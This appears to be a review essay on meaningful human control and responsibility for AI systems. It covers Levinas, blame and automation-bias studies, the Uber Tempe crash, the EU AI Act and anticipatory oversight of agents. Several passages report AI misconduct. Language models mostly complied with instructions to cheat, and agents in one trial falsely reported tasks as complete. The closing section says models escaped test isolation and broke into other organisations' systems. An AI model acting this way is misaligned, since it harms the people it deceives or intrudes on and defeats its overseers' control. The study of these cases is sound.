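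A weakness of the formula is that it limits how much responsibility each person can have but doesn't set a minimum. The hospital could satisfy it by declaring that the nurse is responsible for nothing, the managers only for the budget, and the engineers only for the code. Everyone's responsibility would then stay within their authority, but no one would be responsible for whether patients with unusual heart attacks got help. The fourth property is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the people it links to an outcome regard that outcome as theirs.

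The paper also gives no general measure of how much of each property is enough. Each comes in degrees, and the team thinks a system that completely lacks any one of them isn't under meaningful human control. But a system could have all four and still fall short, and finding out how much of each is sufficient in a given setting would require studying that setting closely. The proposal still needs testing on real systems, since the team developed its list by brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated it with two scenarios, an automated car and a hiring system.

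So engineers can turn part of the account into a specification. They can check whether a screen displays a model's known weaknesses, or whether a log names the person who approved it, but they can't check in the same way whether the hospital chose the right limits for the model. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues seem to agree, because they expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred and want people, not software, to decide when to depart from them. They also want people to be able to conclude that an AI system has no acceptable use in some settings.

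### Levinas on unlimited responsibility

All of this assumes that people can divide up responsibility and eventually fulfil it. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas rejected that assumption. He thought that my responsibility for another person has no limit, that it exists before I choose anything, and that nobody else can take it over from me.

*Ethics as the Task of Being Human* (Perpich, 2025) connects Levinas's view to the catastrophes of the twentieth century, when people used reason to run trains efficiently to extermination camps. Levinas concluded that reasoning can serve violence without contradicting itself. A hospital's queue is nothing like a camp, but his point is relevant to any specification. Showing that a process is consistent, efficient and fully compliant with its rules does not show that it treats people well.

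In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas wrote that the face of another person commands me. By this he meant that when I meet someone who could be hurt, I am already under an obligation, before I have worked out who they are or what I owe them. His later book *Otherwise than Being* is more extreme and describes me as the other person's "hostage". I start out as a "me", someone another person is already calling on, rather than as an "I" who then decides to accept some duties, and I become who I am by responding.

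Levinas doesn't argue for this in the usual way, and Perpich admits that it is hard to turn his descriptions into an argument without losing what he was trying to do. Perpich's best illustration is the biblical story of Cain, who has killed his brother and asks whether he is his brother's keeper. Cain can't sincerely be in doubt, because anyone who claims to owe nothing already understands what it is to owe something. The moon, by contrast, owes nothing to the earth. This is a good reason to think that people can't escape obligation altogether, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim that their obligations are infinite.

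Even so, his view is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to give responsibility to a machine. Like Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, it doesn't depend on machines lacking some ability. If the hospital's AI agent one day met every condition for moral agency, it might have a responsibility of its own, but this wouldn't reduce what the managers owe the patients. Similarly, if I walk past an injured man because someone kinder is coming along behind me, I am still responsible for failing to help him.

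Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, apply Levinas to robots and other AI systems with bodies. They think responsibility emerges in three stages. People first perceive a robot as something like a living being, then interpret what it did in its social setting, and finally feel a demand to act. A robot that begs not to be switched off can make people feel uneasy or guilty, as if someone were pleading with them. But Cheng and Zhang insist that the robot has no fear and no responsibility. It only prompts a sense of responsibility in people, who have to respond.

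Cheng and Zhang's conclusion is faithful to Levinas, but their three stages give too much weight to how a machine looks. The triage model has no face or voice, yet it can do far more harm than a robot that looks appealing when it falls over. They recognise part of this danger when they warn that people may trust a very humanlike machine too much. In the hospital, the call to act comes from the patient. The model matters because it presents a frightened man to the people who could help him as a line on a screen, which a nurse can confirm in a second.

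Levinas's view counts equally against relying too much on design conditions. Suppose the hospital fixes everything in the table and its new model catches 99% of heart attacks of every kind, but it misses one patient's heart attack and he dies. The managers can truthfully tell his daughter that the system met its standard, and this may be a complete defence in court. For Levinas, it doesn't discharge their responsibility, because they were responsible for her father rather than for meeting the standard.

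### The third party

The obvious objection is that nobody could live with infinite responsibility. If the nurse owes everything to each of 200 patients, she can't give any of them what she owes, and the idea that her responsibility is infinite doesn't help her. Perpich agrees that Levinas provides no rule or algorithm for deciding what to do. Levinas has little to contribute to ordinary questions, such as whether it's all right to help a nephew get a job interview.

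Levinas's answer begins with what he called the third party. If there were only one other person in the world, I would owe that person everything. But there are always others, and I am responsible for them too, so I have to ask who has done what to whom and whose claim is most urgent. Levinas called this "comparing incomparables", because each person's claim on me is unlimited but I must still weigh them against one another. People need common standards, laws and institutions to do this, and he regarded such practical questions as a matter of politics.

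In an emergency department, for example, a nurse can help the first patient as soon as he arrives. When a second arrives, she has to compare them, and when there are 200 she needs a procedure. So Levinas gives no reason to object to triage as such, or to thresholds, records and written limits on what a model may do. The hospital needs these things because it is responsible for everyone in the waiting room, and it would fail most of them if it attended to whoever was closest.

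This reply answers the charge that Levinas's ethics is useless, but it also weakens his objection to design conditions. If responsibility requires institutions to measure and compare, then Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are doing necessary work. They could also reply that they never claimed their conditions were sufficient for a system to be good. The objection still stands only as a warning about how people use the conditions. The comparison was necessary, but it may have been unfair to a patient whom the standard didn't fit. Perpich describes Levinas's ethics as a task of asking again and again whether we have done enough for the person in front of us and for all the others.

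Cheng and Zhang try to build this repeated questioning into institutions. They draw on "responsible research and innovation", a framework for governing technology under which developers should anticipate harms, examine their own assumptions, include the people affected, and respond to what they learn. At the hospital, this might mean inviting former patients to help decide which mistakes the model must never make, and reviewing every death in the queue even when the model performed within its limits. A hospital could still treat these requirements as boxes to tick, but meeting them means continuing to look for failures, so no test result at delivery could be enough.

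A hospital could also use talk of unlimited responsibility against its own staff. A manager might tell the nurse that she is responsible for every patient without limit and then give her 200 of them. This would misuse Levinas, who describes responsibility in the first person, as something demanded of *me*, not something I may demand of others. A manager who took that seriously would have to start with his own responsibility, which extends to the nurse as well as the patients, and then ask how many rankings one person can check in twelve hours.

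## Whether people can carry the responsibility assigned to them

Experiments are needed to find out how many rankings one person can check in twelve hours and whether she will regard the results as hers. The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system and accepts that others may hold her to account for it. If people rarely manage both while a machine does most of the work, patients could still die at a hospital that satisfies the condition only on paper.

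### Drivers who feel in control

Some of the best evidence comes from cars, because many drivers already supervise software that steers and brakes for them while the law holds them responsible. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which a driver must watch constantly. Of these interviews, 99 were usable. To test tracking, they searched for passages that mentioned a driving task close to a word such as "safe" or "trust", and then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

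| | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | 41 passages | 13 passages |
| Driver felt unsafe | 0 passages | 37 passages |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, they said the car had failed to do what they wanted. But in about a quarter of the failures, the driver felt safe. Some had a decent reason, like the driver who kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed the car's choice was better than theirs. That is more worrying, because a driver who takes every surprise as a sign of the car's superior skill will struggle to notice a mistake.

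The match between safety and tracking is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had no data from the cars and often took both the driver's feeling and the evidence of what the car did from the same remark. The table counts passages rather than people, and the drivers were volunteers from social media who had joined a test programme. The study does not directly address tracing.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports a study by researchers in Delft that also measured behaviour. In a driving simulator, 24 people drove with software that silently steered towards a motorcyclist in every automated run, so that the driver had to step in. The driver and the software both acted on the steering wheel throughout in one mode, while in the other the software steered until the driver took over. After each run, drivers rated feelings such as control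 and responsibility from 1 to 10.

Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering with the car. The researchers had also expected faster reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but people who reacted more slowly felt more in control. The data supported only one of the 15 links they had predicted between behaviour and feelings. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when it resisted their steering less, although the software couldn't adapt to anyone.

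Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that they had to intervene. The researchers think this instruction was enough to make drivers feel responsible, even where the system may have made the job too hard.

The surprising result about reaction times could easily fail to replicate, because the study had 24 young participants, mostly students and academics, who faced no real danger. The result may also arise because someone who reacts late has to make a bigger correction and so feels more in charge. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on how people feel. If a hospital's nurses said they felt responsible and in control, the hospital would learn very little about whether they could catch a bad ranking.

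### One option or six

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how software that narrows an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. In a simulation, 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, and after each had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to think about.

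People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. The groups didn't differ significantly in how responsible they held the drone's developer, so the one-option group did not shift its responsibility to the developer.

Performance followed the reverse pattern, with only the one-option group making better decisions than the others. This is awkward for anyone who adds a human to a system for both safety and responsibility, because the restriction that made the drone safer here also left the human with little to decide.

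The one-option group could reject the only action offered, but that wouldn't have saved the drone, and they rejected it in only about 3% of their decisions. Their judgment fits the usual view that responsibility requires control, so they weren't necessarily making excuses.

Hospitals should worry more about the two-option result. A triage nurse also has two options, to confirm or overrule, and she may feel fully responsible for a choice she has no time to make properly. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer people a "pseudo-choice" to keep them feeling responsible. But they tested amateurs on a short simulated task and measured only what people felt. A nurse with years of training might notice sooner that her choice wasn't real.

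### Automation bias

Even when people have a real choice, they may not use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People then miss problems the system doesn't flag and act on its bad advice.

One way to measure this, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, is to count how often someone starts with the right answer and drops it after seeing a wrong one from the machine. A hospital can't do this if its nurses see the model's ranking before they form their own view. Showing them the ranking afterwards, at least for a sample of patients, would be an easy improvement.

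In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they liked AI more to begin with. Both problems apply to the triage nurse, who can confirm with a click and overrates the model. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. Evidence on time pressure alone is mixed.

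Experts seem less prone to automation bias, though not immune to it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them, and the studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

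So we can't assume that nurses just click "confirm", but a good model gives them little reason to check. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake in 2,000 rankings. A nurse who confirms 200 per shift will meet such a mistake about once every ten shifts, and if she doesn't recognise it, she may never hear about it. From all the other rankings, she learns that checking is a waste of time. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for what builds up when people's reliance on a system grows faster than the evidence for relying on it. The paper offers no new data, but the idea explains why a fairly reliable model may be harder to supervise than a bad one.

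One proposal is to make reviewers justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. If this took a nurse 30 seconds for each of 200 patients, it would take 100 minutes of her shift. The hospital would therefore have to reserve it for some patients, and choosing the right ones would be the hardest part.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

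A crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody is fully responsible for the harm. In a crumple zone, people blame the wrong person or blame someone more than she deserves. A hospital can have both problems at once if no one is fully responsible for a patient's death and the nurse loses her job anyway.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it. The way people assign blame may make this worse. In the interview study *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who read about misbehaving AI systems often blamed the human user as well, for not understanding what the AI could and couldn't do. In the triage case, this would mean blaming the nurse for not knowing something the vendor could have explained.

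### Whether people blame machines

If people blamed the machine, they might blame the nurse less. An early experiment suggested that people are willing to blame machines, but less so when someone gets hurt. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people a story about "Jarvis", who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The weather determined whether anyone fell ill.

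Participants blamed Jarvis much more if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and this mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the human did. When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company and, oddly, less than a robot whose pollution had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They didn't test this, because they never asked about the robot's makers or owners.

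Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did ask about other people, in five online studies of an AI that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on its own scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings depended heavily on who had chosen the method:

| | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
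| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Blame for the user fell a lot when the AI chose the method. The drop may be fair, since a user who asks only for money has done much less wrong than one who chooses the method. A later study is a better test of how people regard machines, because it swapped the roles. When an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack, the human got 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice.

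Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. In this scenario, people didn't use the AI to excuse its developer. They seem to have traded off blame between the developer and the user more than between either of them and the AI. But Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. All these studies used invented stories, and participants mostly came from rich English-speaking countries.

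### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't order an AI to pay, so it matters who takes on its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases involving generative AI. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

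Of the participants who passed the checks, 36% had given the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the same juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company's share fell even though the AI's 15 points were redistributed among the other parties. If the injury was worth $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $15,000 less after this change.

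How common this is depends on who should have taken on the AI's share of the blame. If the company should have taken on all of it, some blame was misplaced in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If everyone else's share should have grown in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is safer, because the higher one assumes that the company should answer for everything its AI does, which is part of the dispute. Some jurors may also have changed their minds between rounds, and real jurors discuss a case with one another. But even 27% is a lot if the injured person ends up bearing the loss.

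### Cheating through a machine

Managers and engineers, who decide what a system should aim for, can lose their sense of responsibility in a different way from the nurse at the end of the chain. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants rolled it in private ten times and got a cent for every point reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

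| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The study had 597 participants. A second study, with 801, gave almost the same results when people could choose whether to delegate. Vaguer instructions made it easier for people to benefit from a lie without having to ask for one explicitly.

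The dial exaggerates the effect somewhat, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and someone could move it one notch without thinking of it as lying. The stakes were also only a few cents, with no identifiable victim. But these limitations don't easily explain the difference in results between writing rules and choosing examples.

In a third study, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, either for a human or for a language model. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. About half of the humans refused to cheat fully when told to, even though obeying earned them money, while the models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

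Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more prosocial in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In Köbis's experiment, delegation made it easier to hide a selfish motive, and perhaps that matters more than the use of a machine.

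The most useful lesson for the tracing condition is that the way people give instructions can affect how clearly they understand their responsibility. If hospital managers could set a dial between "patient safety" and "short queues", they might choose a setting they would never write down as a rule. If they had to sign a statement of which patients will wait longer, they would be in much less doubt about what they had to answer for.

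### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to apply both conditions.

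The software failed to track the most important reason of all, not to run someone over. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers hadn't programmed it to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, explains that the software kept reclassifying her and restarted its tracking of her movement each time, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, the system's design ruled out emergency braking and left braking to the operator. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes.

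A car with a known blind spot can still be under meaningful human control if somebody reliably compensates for it. That was the operator's job, but she spent much of the approach looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

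The tracing condition is harder to judge. The investigators ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. She presumably also knew that watching the road was her job. On a literal reading, then, one person satisfied both parts of the condition, and Herzberg still died. Unlike the triage nurse, the operator lacked attention rather than knowledge, and inattention is a typical effect of supervising a machine that seldom needs help.

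Uber could have known this. It had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported. According to Streetsblog (2019), the company admitted underestimating how difficult the operators' task would be. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

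Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could fairly say that Uber failed their condition on its stricter reading, which requires people to be able and motivated to prevent harm and requires designers to check that they are. That defence depends heavily on adopting the stricter reading.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so that fell to prosecutors, who declined to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had several seconds of real control and was looking at her phone. But none of the people who had removed her colleague and the car's automatic braking faced charges, even though they had made a lapse both more likely and more dangerous.

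### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 a civil jury divided the fault for a similar lapse. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot had run through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

The federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and it added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

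The two outcomes are less opposed than they look. A criminal court has to decide whether a defendant is guilty, whereas a civil jury can divide fault among several parties by percentage. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, so their claim never reached a jury. The Miami jury accepted that a driver can be mostly to blame for not paying attention and the company that sold the system can still owe a large share, a division that the Arizona prosecution had no way to express. Dividing responsibility this way seems right for Tempe too, whatever the exact percentages.

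### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent such cases by regulating oversight in advance. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

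This covers the first part of the tracing condition quite well, and adds the power to intervene, which the condition doesn't mention. It doesn't cover the second part, because Article 14 doesn't require overseers to see themselves as answerable. Judging by the simulator study, the second part may be easier to meet than the first.

Article 14's bigger omission is time. A nurse with an override button, a training certificate and a leaflet on automation bias would seem to have most of what the article lists, but she would still have only three and a half minutes per patient. A regulator could reply that oversight under those conditions isn't "effective", as the article requires. But companies would then need to know what counts as effective, and the article sets no numerical threshold. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They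 would also divide the work among people who check individual outputs, others who look for patterns over weeks, and compliance staff who enforce the rules.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those for emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

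### Consequences for the competing views

The evidence on meaningful human control is mixed. People seem quite willing to feel responsible, and a briefing may be enough to make them feel that way. But they are much worse at staying alert, and their sense of control is a poor guide to how much they have. This favours placing the main responsibility with someone who has time to study the system's errors and the authority to change the shifts, rather than with whoever clicks "confirm". It also supports the rule from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that nobody's responsibility should exceed their ability. When a person has to act in seconds, limits set in advance will often protect people better than her attention.

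The blame experiments give little support to List's idea that machines could be responsible. They show that people blame robots in stories about potato farming, but not whether a robot has moral agency. They give more support to his practical proposal that someone must accept responsibility before a system goes into use, because jurors would then have less reason to shift the machine's share of responsibility onto a victim.

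The jury experiment adds a specific danger to the worry that companies would use electronic personhood as a shield. Suppose the law let jurors assign fault to an AI, and each defendant had to pay only its own share. Jurors who gave the AI 15% of the fault for a $100,000 loss would leave the victim $15,000 short if the AI had no money. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to make the company liable for the AI's share too.

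Those who deny that responsibility gaps need closing can point out that people in Tempe and Miami had no trouble finding someone to hold responsible. Tigard's claim that responsibility practices adapt to new technology looks right as a description. But practices can adapt badly, and people who can't blame the machine sometimes blame its victim. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's idea of control gaps fits the evidence better. Uber's car was dangerous whenever a tired or bored operator was the only one who could brake in an emergency, even on drives when nobody died. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, Uber should have left the Volvo's automatic brakes on, which it could have done without first settling who would be to blame for a crash.

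## Responsibility for AI agents that act without step-by-step review

Uber's operator had one road to watch, but someone who hands her correspondence to an AI agent, software that plans and carries out a task in many steps, would have to watch dozens of small actions an hour, which is work she uses the agent to avoid. Approving every action could take as much effort as writing the replies herself. If she checks only monthly totals, she may notice a harm too late to prevent it. Baum and colleagues conclude that people, however alert, can't keep control of such agents just by reacting to the agents' actions.

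Under one proposal, "anticipatory oversight", a person controls the agent mostly before and after it acts. She first writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for and what it must respect. The agent works within this agenda, and she then inspects what it did and revises the agenda for next time. She still steps in during the work, but mainly in situations she identified beforehand.

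The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of an automated process into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the part people do worst over long periods, and constantly monitoring an AI agent also defeats the purpose of delegating work to it. So planning, teaching the agent and learning from the result have to provide more of the control.

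### The secretary agent

In the paper's main example, the head of a research group lets an agent sort her messages, draft routine replies, schedule meetings and decline unimportant requests. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the time, so the agent mostly turns down students. The professor considers supervising students one of her most important duties and would object if she saw this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

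In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the agent tracks the professor's proximal reasons and misses a distal one. A human secretary might learn from office life that students matter, and the professor could check in conversation that he had understood. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent has no such professional background, so she has to state her priorities explicitly. This may underrate language models, which are trained on a lot of text about universities and can probably infer that supervision matters. But a model can't infer from that text that this professor would rather keep a journalist waiting than a student.

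Her agenda would contain four kinds of material:

- **Purposes.** The agent should keep her correspondence moving and protect her time for research and supervision.
- **Limits of authority.** It may decline meetings but may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations.** Students depend on her in a way that journalists don't, and collaborators trust her with confidential work.
- **Triggers for handing back.** It must ask her before it refuses the same student twice, or when it isn't sure who someone is.

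The considerations are reasons with exceptions rather than rules. For example, the agent may normally decline an unsolicited request from a journalist, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. Nobody could list every such exception in advance, so the professor has to keep inspecting the agent's work to find anything she forgot to write down and any conflicts she has never settled in her own mind.

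The software must therefore meet three demands. It must let her express reasons along with their exceptions, check the agent's record against those reasons, and make changes that take effect soon. A million logged justifications that no human could read would fail the second demand. Baum and colleagues also cite a trial in which agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't, so an inspector can't rely on the agent's own reports. If a high-risk system can't meet the demands, they would postpone its use rather than relax the demands.

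### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp worried that if everyone shares the same good reasons, tracking them can't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that reasons enter the agenda through someone's role. A professor has a particular duty to her students because she supervises them, even if everyone has some reason to want students to do well. Her university's confidentiality rules likewise bind her because she is a member of the university.

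Much of the agenda also comes from her roles, since most of her duties existed before she bought the agent. But her roles can conflict. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. If she hasn't said which comes first, the agent will decide, and she may learn of the choice only from its record.

This answer works well for the professor, because she alone instructs the agent. It helps less in the triage case, where the nurse, the managers and the engineers all had duties to the patient through their roles. Looking at roles narrows the list of people who might be responsible from everyone to a few dozen, but the hospital would still have to decide which of them sets the agenda.

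### Strict moral answerability

Suppose the professor writes a careful agenda and inspects the agent's work every week, but the agent still exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias would say she lacked the control that responsibility requires. Baum and colleagues say she is still answerable, meaning she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, after the strict offences in law that require no intention or negligence.

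The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgment, so that it makes sense for her to review how she makes such decisions. If the professor's agenda was flawless, she has nothing to review. Shoemaker also requires that the person had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did.

Baum and colleagues use a reply that Kiener, one of the paper's authors, had already given:

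1. Answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against a harm.
2. Someone can respond to those reasons in advance, by taking precautions against that type of harm.
3. Anyone whose role obliges her to guard against a type of harm has this earlier opportunity.
4. So she is answerable for harms of that type, even those she couldn't have foreseen.

Whether the professor is responsible depends on how broadly we describe the type. She could take precautions against leaks of confidential work, but not against a leak through an unknown quirk of the software. If the description is broad enough, anyone who uses an agent must answer for everything it does. A person's role is supposed to limit how broad the description can be. This probably works for supervisors and surgeons, because their duties are fairly settled, but nobody has yet settled what the owner of an AI agent has to guard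 against.

This kind of answerability exists even if no one volunteers for it, unlike the kind people create by taking responsibility after a harm. The neglected student and the collaborator whose draft leaked can each demand an explanation from the professor because the agenda should have protected their interests. They keep that right even if the professor can't reconstruct which factors affected the agent's choices.

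### Justifications and excuses

When the student asks why he couldn't get a meeting, the professor might offer a justification, saying that the refusals were correct because everything that took his place was more urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that the agent should have treated him differently but arguing that blaming her would be unfair because she couldn't reasonably have known about the gap in her agenda. If she has neither a justification nor an excuse, she may deserve blame.

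The difference also matters to the student. If he accepts a justification, he has no grounds for complaint and shouldn't expect anything to change. If the professor offers an excuse, she concedes that he had grounds for complaint, and she should then revise the agenda. She might also reply that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it, and sometimes all she can properly do is apologise.

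### Four kinds of failure

To work out who has to give the explanation, Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which anticipatory oversight can fail.

| Failure | Example | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | The professor leaves students out of the agenda. | The professor |
| **Translation** | She writes that students usually come first, but the software can store only a fixed ranking of senders. | The provider |
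| **Compliance** | The agent receives a usable agenda and declines the students anyway. | The provider |
| **Inspection** | Nobody compares the week's refusals with the agenda. | The professor, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

The student sees the same refusal in all four cases, so someone has to investigate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that many failures that look like the model's begin elsewhere in the system, which is a reason not to start by blaming the model. It adds that no reviewer inspects the whole of a very large body of code, so the evidence will be missing unless someone arranged to record it.

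Baum and colleagues argue that the provider and the professor can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so holding one more responsible doesn't make the other less so. This is right for explanations, because the student can hear one from each, but any money owed has to be divided between them. And if the professor and the provider each tell the student to ask the other, it will feel to him much as if neither were responsible.

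### Whether this closes the gap

Baum and colleagues say their account closes the gap in accountability, but they leave open who should pay. Their claim about accountability is mostly right, because the victim has someone to ask if someone's role covers the harm. But if everyone took proper care, there is still nobody to blame, so Matthias's gap remains. The account also guarantees only that someone owes an answer, which may be that nobody knows why the agent acted as it did.

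Baum and colleagues consider the objection that this makes responsibility a matter of luck. Two professors might write the same agenda with the same care, yet only one professor's agent meets a situation that causes it to leak a draft. They accept that it is partly luck whether an agenda covers the cases that come up, but argue that bad luck doesn't put the professor at fault, because she can still offer an excuse. That is correct in principle, but people who know that a draft leaked may easily believe that any careful agenda would have prevented it. A fair inquiry would compare her agenda with what other careful people in her position had written before the leak.

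The objection about an illusion of control is more serious. A company can produce agendas, inspection schedules and logs without controlling its agents. Longo similarly warns that organisations often assume they can secure responsibility through logs, reviews and formal authorisations, which may demonstrate control only on paper. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements can't prevent this false appearance of control but do make it easier to recognise. The definition of tracking suggests testing for it by changing the agenda and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the professor adds that students come first and the next week's refusals look the same, her agenda isn't guiding the agent.

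Strict answerability could even make the illusion worse. An employer might give an assistant an agent, a standard agenda and no time to inspect anything, then send her every complaint. She would have a good excuse but would still have to face angry people, like the person in a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues insist that organisations give overseers the time and attention the job needs. That condition should limit who is answerable in the first place, so if the assistant has no time to inspect, the employer should answer for the agent.

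### The incidents of 2026

Baum and colleagues consider only a single person supervising one or more agents. They leave out agents that negotiate with one another and supervision by several people or an institution. The best-known failures of 2026 had several of these features. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had left out some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in how others judge them.

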